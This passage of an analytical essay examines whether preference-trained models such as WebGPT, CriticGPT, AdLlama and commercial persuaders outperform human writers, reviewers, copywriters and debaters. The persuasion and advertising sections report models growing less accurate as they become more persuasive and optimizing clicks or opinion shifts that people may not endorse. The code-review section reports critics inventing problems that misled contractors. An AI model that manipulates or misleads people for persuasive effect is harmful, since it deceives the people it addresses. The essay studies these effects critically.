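According to OpenAI's announcement, the best system's answers were about as factually accurate as the demonstrators'. So its advantage presumably came from other things the judges weighed, such as how much helpful information an answer gave or how clear it was.

WebGPT did worse than people on unfamiliar questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. In the original study, people answered truthfully 94% of the time and the best model 58%. WebGPT's best system reached 75%, and 54% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The second figure is needed because, as Evans, Lin and Hilton explain, a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when its prompt told it to be truthful, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer.

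Some of WebGPT's errors came from the pages it quoted. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. In a small test of 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, the researchers found signs that the model was less accurate when a question was worded as if the false belief were true.

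WebGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3, but it had both a browser and a reward model, so their effects can't be separated using the TruthfulQA scores. A test on trivia questions comes closer to isolating the browser's effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a few hundred trivia questions, and it answered 58.7% of new ones correctly. When they also gave it answers researched by the imitation-only version of WebGPT, it got 69.5%. So demonstrations and web access added about 11 points without any preference training.

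### Anthropic's assistant and freelance writers

Bai and colleagues trained a model with 52 billion parameters to hold conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. When asking for help, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In other conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so that training could steer the model away from such replies. The researchers trained one model to be both helpful and harmless, and another on only the helpfulness data.

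Unlike WebGPT, neither model trained on demonstrations that contractors had written for it. The crowdworkers contributed only judgments, and the writers who later competed with the models contributed nothing to the training. The study therefore tests whether a model that learned from crowdworkers' choices can match people who earn at least part of their living by writing, but it cannot show that a model outdid its own contributors at writing.

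The researchers hired the writers on Upwork, choosing people with successful past work and good reviews. They gave the writers some examples and asked for near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation, had each model write 17 replacements, and used the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. This was a harder test than WebGPT's because it didn't use each model's best reply, although using the middle one does screen out the occasional terrible reply.

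Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time ("about 57%" elsewhere in the paper). They preferred the purely helpful model's replies to the writers' 51% of the time.

The order of the two models does not fit the paper's other rankings. Those use Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a lead of d points predicts a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The helpful-and-harmless model's 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 42 points over the writers, and the purely helpful model's 51% to a lead of about 7. The helpful-and-harmless model should then be about 35 points above the purely helpful one and beat it 55% of the time, which does not match how the models did in the crowdworkers' own conversations. Bai and colleagues suspect that the writers' prompts differ from what crowdworkers usually ask. They kept the models' rankings and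 drew the writers' Elo score as a wide band.

So the models' lead over the writers is small and depends on the choice of questions. Even with perfectly representative questions, separating 51% from an even split with a 95% margin of error would take about 9,600 comparisons, while separating 56% would take about 260.

Bai and colleagues were cautious about the result. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" that a model could easily handle, and that the conversations were often unrealistic, since few people would get much practical value from such help. They expected that they could write plenty of questions on which people would do better. When they asked whether five is greater than seven, the model answered yes. They also expected that a skilled human assistant working over chat would still be much more useful than their models.

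### When the writer was wrong

Sometimes the model may have won simply because the writer did a poor job. One writer invented a request from a person who was unsure how fracking works, had heard that it harms the environment but creates jobs, and wanted to know everything the assistant knew about it. The writer began the "ideal" reply by admitting to not knowing exactly how fracking works, then said that the jobs often put workers in danger because 16% of fracking sites have led to oil spills and other accidents. Bai and colleagues call the statistic "arguably a bit misleading", though presumably the writer didn't intend to mislead, and say that the model's reply may simply be better.

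The model wrote that fracking injects water and chemicals into the ground at high pressure to release oil. It listed the main environmental worries, mentioned jobs and described the disagreement. The reply was rather general and gave no figures, which left less room for error. But it did answer the question, unlike the reply from the writer who had made up the question.

In another example, the writer and the model both corrected a short text about a shopping trip. The model also explained the errors, and listed among them a confusion between "shop" and "shoppe" that was not in the text. In a third example, about the origin of the word "gaol", the model's answer sounds as learned as the writer's but contains subtle mistakes, which Bai and colleagues think most readers would miss without a reference work. They conclude that human feedback no longer properly penalizes errors this subtle.

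The crowdworkers were not well placed to catch such errors. The researchers had selected the most prolific crowdworkers mainly for how well they wrote, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not expect the crowdworkers to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 74% for WebGPT's labelers and researchers.

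### Stronger writers and expert judges

Both studies average over all their writers, so neither shows how the model would do against the best one. With averages this close to 50%, the strongest writers may well have beaten the models. Nakano and colleagues might have been able to compare their model with at least some writers individually, because a few people produced much of their demonstration dataset.

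Expert judges might also have chosen differently. Xu, Song and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' explanations for their choices with 50 from WebGPT's annotators. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the annotators 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the annotators, who cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific. Some of the gap may arise because the two groups judged different questions and WebGPT's annotators wrote much shorter explanations. It is also unclear how much the annotators' preference for concise answers affected the reward model, since Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that reward scores learned from the WebGPT data rise strongly with answer length.

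References make up for some of a judge's missing expertise, but Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for finding sources that will convince judges, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In the later *Search Arena* study (2025), users favoured answers with more citations, whereas *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people tended to prefer fewer but more varied ones.

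*OpenScholar* (2024) tested a system that searches scientific papers and writes answers to questions about the literature. Experts compared its answers with 108 that other experts had written. They preferred the system's answers 70% of the time when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model that the researchers had trained. They preferred GPT-4o's answers only 31% of the time when it worked without the system. Since GPT-4o was the same with and without the system, the increase from 31% to 70% came from the system and not from extra preference training.

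## Code review: finding bugs that paid reviewers missed

The win rates so far all depend on judges who may not notice wrong answers. Code review allows a firmer test, because someone who knows where a program's bug is can check whether a reviewer found it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT quotes passages from an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming harder to spot. They drew their human reviewers from the same pool of contractors that supplied CriticGPT's training data, so the study compares a model with its own contributors.

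### Planting the bugs

Contractors added subtle bugs to Python code from ChatGPT's answers. In the paper's example, ChatGPT wrote a function that makes a list of n empty lists. The contractor replaces its main line with a shorter one that looks equivalent but creates n references to a single list, so a change to one appears in all of them. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

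The researchers gave contractors access to a model critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug at least once in three tries. They did not strictly enforce this request, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and the models to find.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor also rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any other serious problem, and contained nitpicks or invented problems. The text lengths listed in the appendix imply about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

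A contractor who has planted a bug can judge critiques of the code much better than one who comes to it fresh, because she can recognize that a critique has found the bug even if she would have missed it in someone else's code. Training could therefore reward the critic for finding bugs that most of its contributors would have overlooked. When the researchers trained critics without the code containing planted bugs, those critics did far worse in an automated evaluation. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when there was no known bug to look for, which made the reward model worse.

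### Training and search

The researchers then trained the critic with RLHF. Its reward model learned from the contractors' overall rankings and from as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as the computing budget allowed.

When CriticGPT reviews an answer, it also uses a search procedure, which is a more elaborate form of best-of-n. The program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code, and the critic writes four versions of what follows. The reward model picks the best two, and the program makes the critic extend each of them with another quoted passage, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 critiques of various lengths. The program keeps the one with the highest total:

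total = reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages

The researchers choose m, the amount added to a critique's score for each passage it comments on. Suppose one critique comments on two passages and scores 1.0, while another comments on five and scores 0.7. With m at 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With m at 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, so the longer one does. A larger m therefore produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. In the main tests, CriticGPT commented on about four passages per answer.

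### What the critics caught

The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Other contractors, who were given a description of the known bug, then rated the human and model critiques without knowing who had written them.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues show the detection rates as bars without figures, but judging by the axis of another plot, the models caught around 70% to 80% of the bugs. Judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The models did this well even though contractors had tried to choose bugs that a model would miss, and no one had similarly checked the bugs against human reviewers.

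The second test set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own. Judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 62.8% of the time on this set. But the researchers could include only errors that a contractor had already pointed out, so the set leaves out errors that every contractor missed. The evidence that the model finds more bugs than people do therefore comes mainly from the planted bugs, which were more severe and harder for people to catch.

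The paper gives no sample sizes for these tests, but it gives a 69% confidence interval for the second result, from 60.5% to 65.1%. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%. If the comparisons were independent, an interval this wide would imply roughly 450 of them.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless. According to the abstract, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in total.

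These errors are harder to verify than the planted bugs because there was no answer key. The critic also chose which answers to send for review, which may explain part of the gap between 24% and 6%. A confident critique can persuade a contractor that a sound answer is faulty. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, reports that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

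### False alarms and teamwork

The models reported nonexistent problems and nitpicks much more often than the human reviewers did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high". In one example, a function is supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", which would also allow files from a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT found this security hole. It also listed as a fault that the function could only read files, although nobody had asked for one that could write to them.

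To reduce false alarms, the researchers had contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems. Judges preferred them to unaided contractors' critiques 60.4% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques.

A controlled experiment with 29 professional developers was less encouraging. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared fully manual reviews with reviews that started from a language model's critique. Developers given the critique found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. They tended to focus on the code the model had flagged and search less elsewhere.

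### What the critique training added

CriticGPT and the ChatGPT baseline started from the same version of GPT-4. Comparing them shows the combined effect of the search and training specifically on critiques. The baseline doesn't show what a model could do without preference training, because OpenAI had already trained it with RLHF, using much more data and computing power than for CriticGPT.

On ChatGPT's natural errors, judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, partly, according to OpenAI, because CriticGPT's had fewer nitpicks and invented problems. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human contractors' 62.8% of the time. If the odds multiply as they do in a reward model, ChatGPT's critiques would have beaten the contractors' about half the time, give or take eight percentage points. The critique training and search may therefore explain all of CriticGPT's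 advantage over the contractors on natural errors. They can't explain all of it on planted bugs, because ordinary ChatGPT already caught many more of those than the contractors did.

The critique training improved detection of planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching that improvement with a bigger model alone would take about 30 times as much computing power in the first stage of training. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies to the kind of bug CriticGPT had trained on. On natural errors, CriticGPT without search was more accurate than ChatGPT but could be less thorough. It was both more accurate and more thorough than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

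Like the Reddit summarization study, this one has no control model trained only to imitate careful human work, although the contractors had already written thousands of bug descriptions that could have served as demonstrations. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the difficult bugs and their descriptions rather than from the comparisons.

### Contractors and better reviewers

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why the contractors did worse, and attributed most of the difference to three causes. The largest was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. The shorter reviews may reflect effort more than ability, since a reviewer who reports one bug and stops might have found another by continuing.

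Time pressure is a less likely explanation, because the paper describes no time limit for these reviews and 50 minutes is fairly long for a short piece of code. But the contractors were not the best available reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think it is "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models", and they don't report separate results for the strongest contractors.

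In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to compare two solutions to a difficult programming competition problem and pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this is because they had made many attempts to find correct solutions to such hard problems, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

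Experts can also miss errors because they don't look for them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist remarked that an AI reviewer, unlike the human ones, had gone through the authors' published code and found problems in the analysis.

### Later systems and working engineers

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained answers, whereas engineers usually review changes to large projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in a later OpenAI post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They trained its successor, part of the GPT-5-Codex model, specifically to review code, and gave it access to the whole project and the ability to run code. They do not say how much of that training relied on human preferences.

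The new reviewer is designed to raise fewer false alarms, even though it misses some bugs as a result, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Engineers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, though an engineer may also act on one that is wrong or trivial. Trębacz and colleagues did not measure how often human reviewers' comments led to changes.

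*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares models with working engineers on 1,000 past code changes from 98 established open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and the rest were found only afterwards. The models reviewed each change but were not told that it contained a bug.

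The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. The human figure is 50% because the researchers built the test from 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Claude found 321 of the bugs that reviewers had missed (64.2%) and missed 102 of those they had caught (20.4%). Human reviewers were relatively better at problems that make code hard to maintain, and worse at severe bugs.

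Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure adds the bugs Claude found in the second half to all the bugs in the first half. Real teams might do worse if reviewers rely on the model to guide their search, as the 29 developers did. The test also doesn't count false alarms.

Detection rates were up to 25.5% lower on 800 further changes from a company's private code, which cannot have been in the models' training data. This was partly because fewer of these bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. The models could also rely too heavily on written claims about the code. In one open-source case, all of them approved a faulty condition because it was presented as working in both a code comment and the author's description.

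These results also can't show what preference training contributed. Yang and colleagues tested general-purpose commercial models and did not describe how the developers trained them. The best model's score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, but any part of the training could have caused the increase.

Synthetic bugs can make models look better than they are on real code. This matters for CriticGPT because its clearest win was on planted bugs. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models and reported an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic examples but only 0.066 on real code changes. The size of the change was a major factor, so synthetic bugs may not explain the whole drop. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs, synthetic bugs also hid some of the models' misses.

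False alarms remain common too. The models in *RTLReviewBench* often rejected correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same problem on standard programming exercises, and more elaborate prompts made it worse.

Even so, AI reviewers find real bugs in mature software. *Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts a February 2026 talk in which Stenberg, speaking for the open-source project curl, said it had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools. Some were problems that conventional bug-finding programs could not look for. Stenberg added that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

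## Advertising and persuasion: training on what people do

Most writing has no planted bug for a judge to look for. But advertising and persuasion are meant to change what people do or believe, and researchers can measure that change instead of relying on judges' opinions. An advertisement can attract clicks whether or not anyone would call it well written. Meta has trained a language model on clicks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, have similarly used changes in political opinion.

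### From click rates to a reward model

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations on the text an advertiser writes for a Facebook ad. The advertiser can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once. Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

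Before this tool existed, many advertisers wrote several versions of an ad by hand so that Facebook could test them. The researchers used versions that had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in the main text. Meta had each version's click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad was on someone's screen. The researchers paired the versions and labelled the one with the higher rate in each pair as preferred. This gave them about 7 million comparisons, five times as many as Meta had collected from paid annotators for Llama 2.

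The researchers kept only texts with at least 2,000 views, so each click rate reflects the choices of thousands of people. The labels are still noisy. If two texts both have a true click rate of 3%, their measured rates after 2,000 views each will differ by half a percentage point or more about a third of the time, just by chance. A text may also do well because Facebook's delivery system showed it to a more receptive audience.

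The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs with the usual RLHF loss function. They also tried predicting the click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts, which matters more here than predicting the exact rate. The pairwise model picked the text with the higher click rate in only about 57% of new pairs. Part of the shortfall is probably due to random noise in the labels, which no model can predict.

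Meta's tool already used a language model trained by imitation. Meta had fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, on examples of rewritten ads. A larger language model wrote all the examples for the first version, and contractors wrote additional ones for the second. Both the larger model and the contractors followed instructions such as to shorten the ad, make it clearer or turn it into a question.

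The researchers trained the second version further with reinforcement learning and called the result AdLlama. Besides the usual KL penalty, they subtracted a penalty for length, because the model tended to write overly long ads. Even with these penalties, the model eventually overoptimized: its reward-model score kept rising while its ads became irrelevant or repetitive. To choose a version from before that point, the researchers used a second reward model trained on different data and had people compare a small number of ads. Human opinions about the writing therefore still helped decide which model went into the test.

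AdLlama's reward doesn't depend on accuracy. Lin and Ma (2024), in *Generating Attractive and Authentic Copywriting from Customer Reviews*, found that rewarding attractiveness alone can make promotional text less faithful to its source, so they added separate rewards for agreeing with the customer's review and for including useful information. However, they based their measure of attractiveness on GPT-3.5's choices between texts, which don't show whether real customers would respond.

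### The test on Facebook

The trial of AdLlama ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly assigned 17,217 of them to AdLlama and the rest to the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of ads.

After adjustment for past click rates and other characteristics, advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the others, an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13% for the relative increase. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it, a relative difference of about 13%. AdLlama probably did increase clicks, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

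Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, although they created about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. But some of the extra clicks may come from having more texts rather than better ones, because more versions of each ad give Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, much as in best-of-n, but with real readers doing the scoring. On the other hand, the click rates include ads for which the advertiser used none of the model's suggestions, which would make the effect of the suggestions look smaller.

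The comparison between the two models is cleaner than most in this field because AdLlama is the imitation model plus one more stage of training. But that stage also introduced a much richer source of data. The trial had no third group whose model simply imitated the ads with the highest click rates, so it can't separate the value of reinforcement learning from the value of knowing which ads people clicked on. The Reddit summarization study lacked the same control. Both models also started from a Llama 2 chat model that had already been through RLHF, so the trial doesn't measure what ordinary preference training contributes.

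An earlier experiment with email subject lines suggests that ordinary preference training may contribute little to this kind of task. In *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), researchers prompted ChatGPT to write an engaging subject line for each post. These subject lines led to 6.5% fewer user sessions than those from a simple rule-based program. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's comparisons, but apparently that did not teach it what would bring these users back to the site.

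The researchers also tested pairs of subject lines against each other and trained a reward model on which one had the higher click rate. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes a similar system, which used a reward model to choose between ChatGPT's suggestions. Choosing from more candidates gave no clear improvement over choosing between two, though a technical problem in the experiment may have hidden an improvement.

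### No copywriter in the comparison

The Facebook trial compared two models with each other but not with a professional copywriter, so it can't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

Meta should be able to make a weaker comparison with data it already has, because advertisers could run their own text alongside the model's versions, and Facebook records clicks for each version. But the published results combine all of an advertiser's ads. Even if the model's versions did better than the originals, the model would only have beaten typical advertisers, many of whom have no training in writing ads. Comparing it with the best copywriters would require a separate test, with the same products, the same audience and perhaps the same number of attempts.

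The clicks in the training data came from Facebook users, who were not trying to judge writing, and the texts came from advertisers trying to sell things. Neither group was doing a careful version of the model's task, so beating them would be less impressive than WebGPT's narrow win over its paid demonstrators.

Clicks are themselves a stand-in for sales, which are what advertisers usually want. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because sales are much rarer, which makes sales rates far noisier. An ad that drew more clicks from curious people but no more buyers would still earn a higher reward.

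### Political opinions as a training signal

Persuasion experiments measure something between people's opinions of a piece of writing and their actions. Participants answer a survey about a political question before and after a conversation. An argument that changes their answers counts as persuasive even if they don't recognize it as a good one, but the measure still relies on what they report about their own views.

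In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a set of statements, then chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, for about nine minutes on average, and then rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

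They tested several possible ways to make the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Best of eight prompts instead of a basic one | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Open models: imitating successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Open models: reward model chooses each reply | 2.3 |
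| Commercial models: reward model chooses each reply | 0.6 |

The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. They then used best-of-n at each turn of the conversation, where the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose the one with the highest predicted effect.

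The open models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one small and one very large. The reward model raised the small one's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because those models' replies vary less, the same problem that the WebGPT researchers suspected.

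Unlike the Facebook trial, this study has something like an imitation control. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and this produced no significant gain. At first sight, that is good evidence that a reward model can extract something from the data that imitation can't.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the reward model could choose from at least 12 replies at every turn, while the imitating model had one attempt. Second, a large change of opinion in a single conversation may depend more on the participant than on the model's arguments. If so, the "most persuasive" conversations may not have been much better than the rest, and imitating them would not help much. A reward model can average out these differences between participants over tens of thousands of conversations.

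The largest difference between models of similar size was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. They attribute the difference to changes in how OpenAI trained the model after its base stage, but OpenAI has not said what it changed, so it is unclear whether preference training was responsible.

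### The loss of accuracy

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

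Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive. The most effective prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, reduced accuracy much more in some models. With that prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

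Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, persuasion rose with the total number of factual claims, and after accounting for that number, inaccurate claims had no extra effect. The most likely explanation for the errors is that the models ran short of well-supported facts and added less reliable claims. The reward model scored replies only by their expected effect on opinion, so it penalized errors only when they made a reply less convincing.

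### Debaters and professional fundraisers

The 2025 experiments compared models with each other, while *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with people. In four experiments, 6,923 participants had text conversations with a persuader without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The first three experiments used ten UK policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy.

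The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten questions, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

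| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for crowd workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 when each group was compared with the AI in the same experiment. But the debaters themselves improved by only about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

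Unlike the studies of paid writers, this one also examined individual performance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average of 13.9 points. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9. These estimates are rough, since the groups averaged only 8 to 25 conversations per person and the statistical method pulls uncertain results towards the group average. Even without that adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates (the coached debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

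So a model can beat some of the strongest available humans at this task, but the study doesn't show that preference training made this possible. The researchers used commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without training them further for persuasion or using a reward model to choose replies. They used the prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, so measurements of opinion influenced the result through their choice of instructions. The developers had trained these models in many ways before release, and outsiders can't attribute the result to any one step. As far as anyone knows, none of the debaters or canvassers had supplied the training data, so the models outperformed outside experts rather than the people who contributed to their training.

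Much of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The experiment's rules also held the debaters back, since they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

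The AI only tied with coached debaters at their own pace, though that is still a strong result. The Reddit summaries had to be corrected for length, but these results don't, because the longer messages did change more minds. That isn't evidence, however, that the AI argues better, sentence for sentence, than a champion debater.

The fourth experiment measured how much participants donated. After a conversation, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human fundraisers were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. In the June 2026 version of the paper, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 17.2p compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.4p. In a later revision, the two figures are 21.3p and 6.6p.

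The AI had a clear lead of 10.8p in the June version (95% interval 6.4p to 15.1p). The paper's claim that the AI was "nearly 3x more effective" is less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could have been anywhere from zero to about 13p. The sums were also small, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might be more persuasive face to face, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

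### Effects people might not endorse

Clicks and donations are in one way better evidence than raters' choices, because in a randomized experiment they show that the model's writing made people do something they would not otherwise have done. But people often do things they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Readers may dislike click-bait and still click on it, as *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out. The study compared language models' predictions with readers' clicks in randomized tests of headlines. When the models were asked which headline they would click on, their answers differed systematically from readers' choices. Models fine-tuned on past clicks predicted those choices better than any model that had only been asked. Training on behaviour can therefore teach a model things that stated preferences leave out, possibly including weaknesses that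 readers would rather not have exploited.

The Facebook trial has this problem too. It measured whether people clicked and whether advertisers used the suggestions, and both can improve while readers find the ads more annoying. Jiang and colleagues leave users' wider experience to future work.

Which behaviour the reward measures also matters. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. A reward model trained on changes of opinion might therefore do little to produce signatures. A model trained to collect signatures might get them from people whose opinion of the cause had hardly changed.

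Lasting change would be some sign that people endorse the effect. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to the debaters, the canvassers or the AI. For most of them, the conversation had taken place about five to ten months earlier. The effects on opinion had faded substantially, whether the persuader was human or AI. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 and the same choice, and the original conversation no longer had a detectable effect on what they gave.

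People also forget good arguments, so the fading of a persuasive effect doesn't show that they regret being persuaded. A more direct test of regret would be to show participants which of the persuader's claims were false, then ask whether they still agreed with the policy or wanted their money back.

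## Jokes and fiction: comparison with the best human writers

The persuasion study compared models with outside experts. *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest allows a more direct test of the ceiling argument. Researchers have trained models on captions that readers sent in, and because the contest ranks its entries, they can compare the models' captions with the best human ones as well as with ordinary ones.

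### The contest and its ratings

Each week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers suggest one. When Radev, Stent and colleagues described the contest in *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), editors chose three of more than 5,000 entries, and readers picked the funniest.

The magazine later added a round of crowd ratings. Editors first remove offensive or clearly unfunny entries, then visitors to a website rate the rest as unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The editors use these ratings when making their final choice. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released the data from 365 contests, with about 2.2 million captions and 284 million ratings.

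An average contest has about 6,000 captions and 780,000 ratings. The website shows promising captions more often, so the top 5% get about 820 ratings each and the bottom half about 85. The average caption scores 1.21, and even the ten best in each contest average 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny".

### Training on the ratings

Zhang and colleagues did most of their training on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. It can't see images, so it worked from a written description of each cartoon. They first trained it to imitate captions picked at random from past contests. For RLHF and DPO, they paired captions for the same cartoon and kept only pairs with clearly different ratings:

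rating(preferred) − rating(rejected) ≥ 3 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

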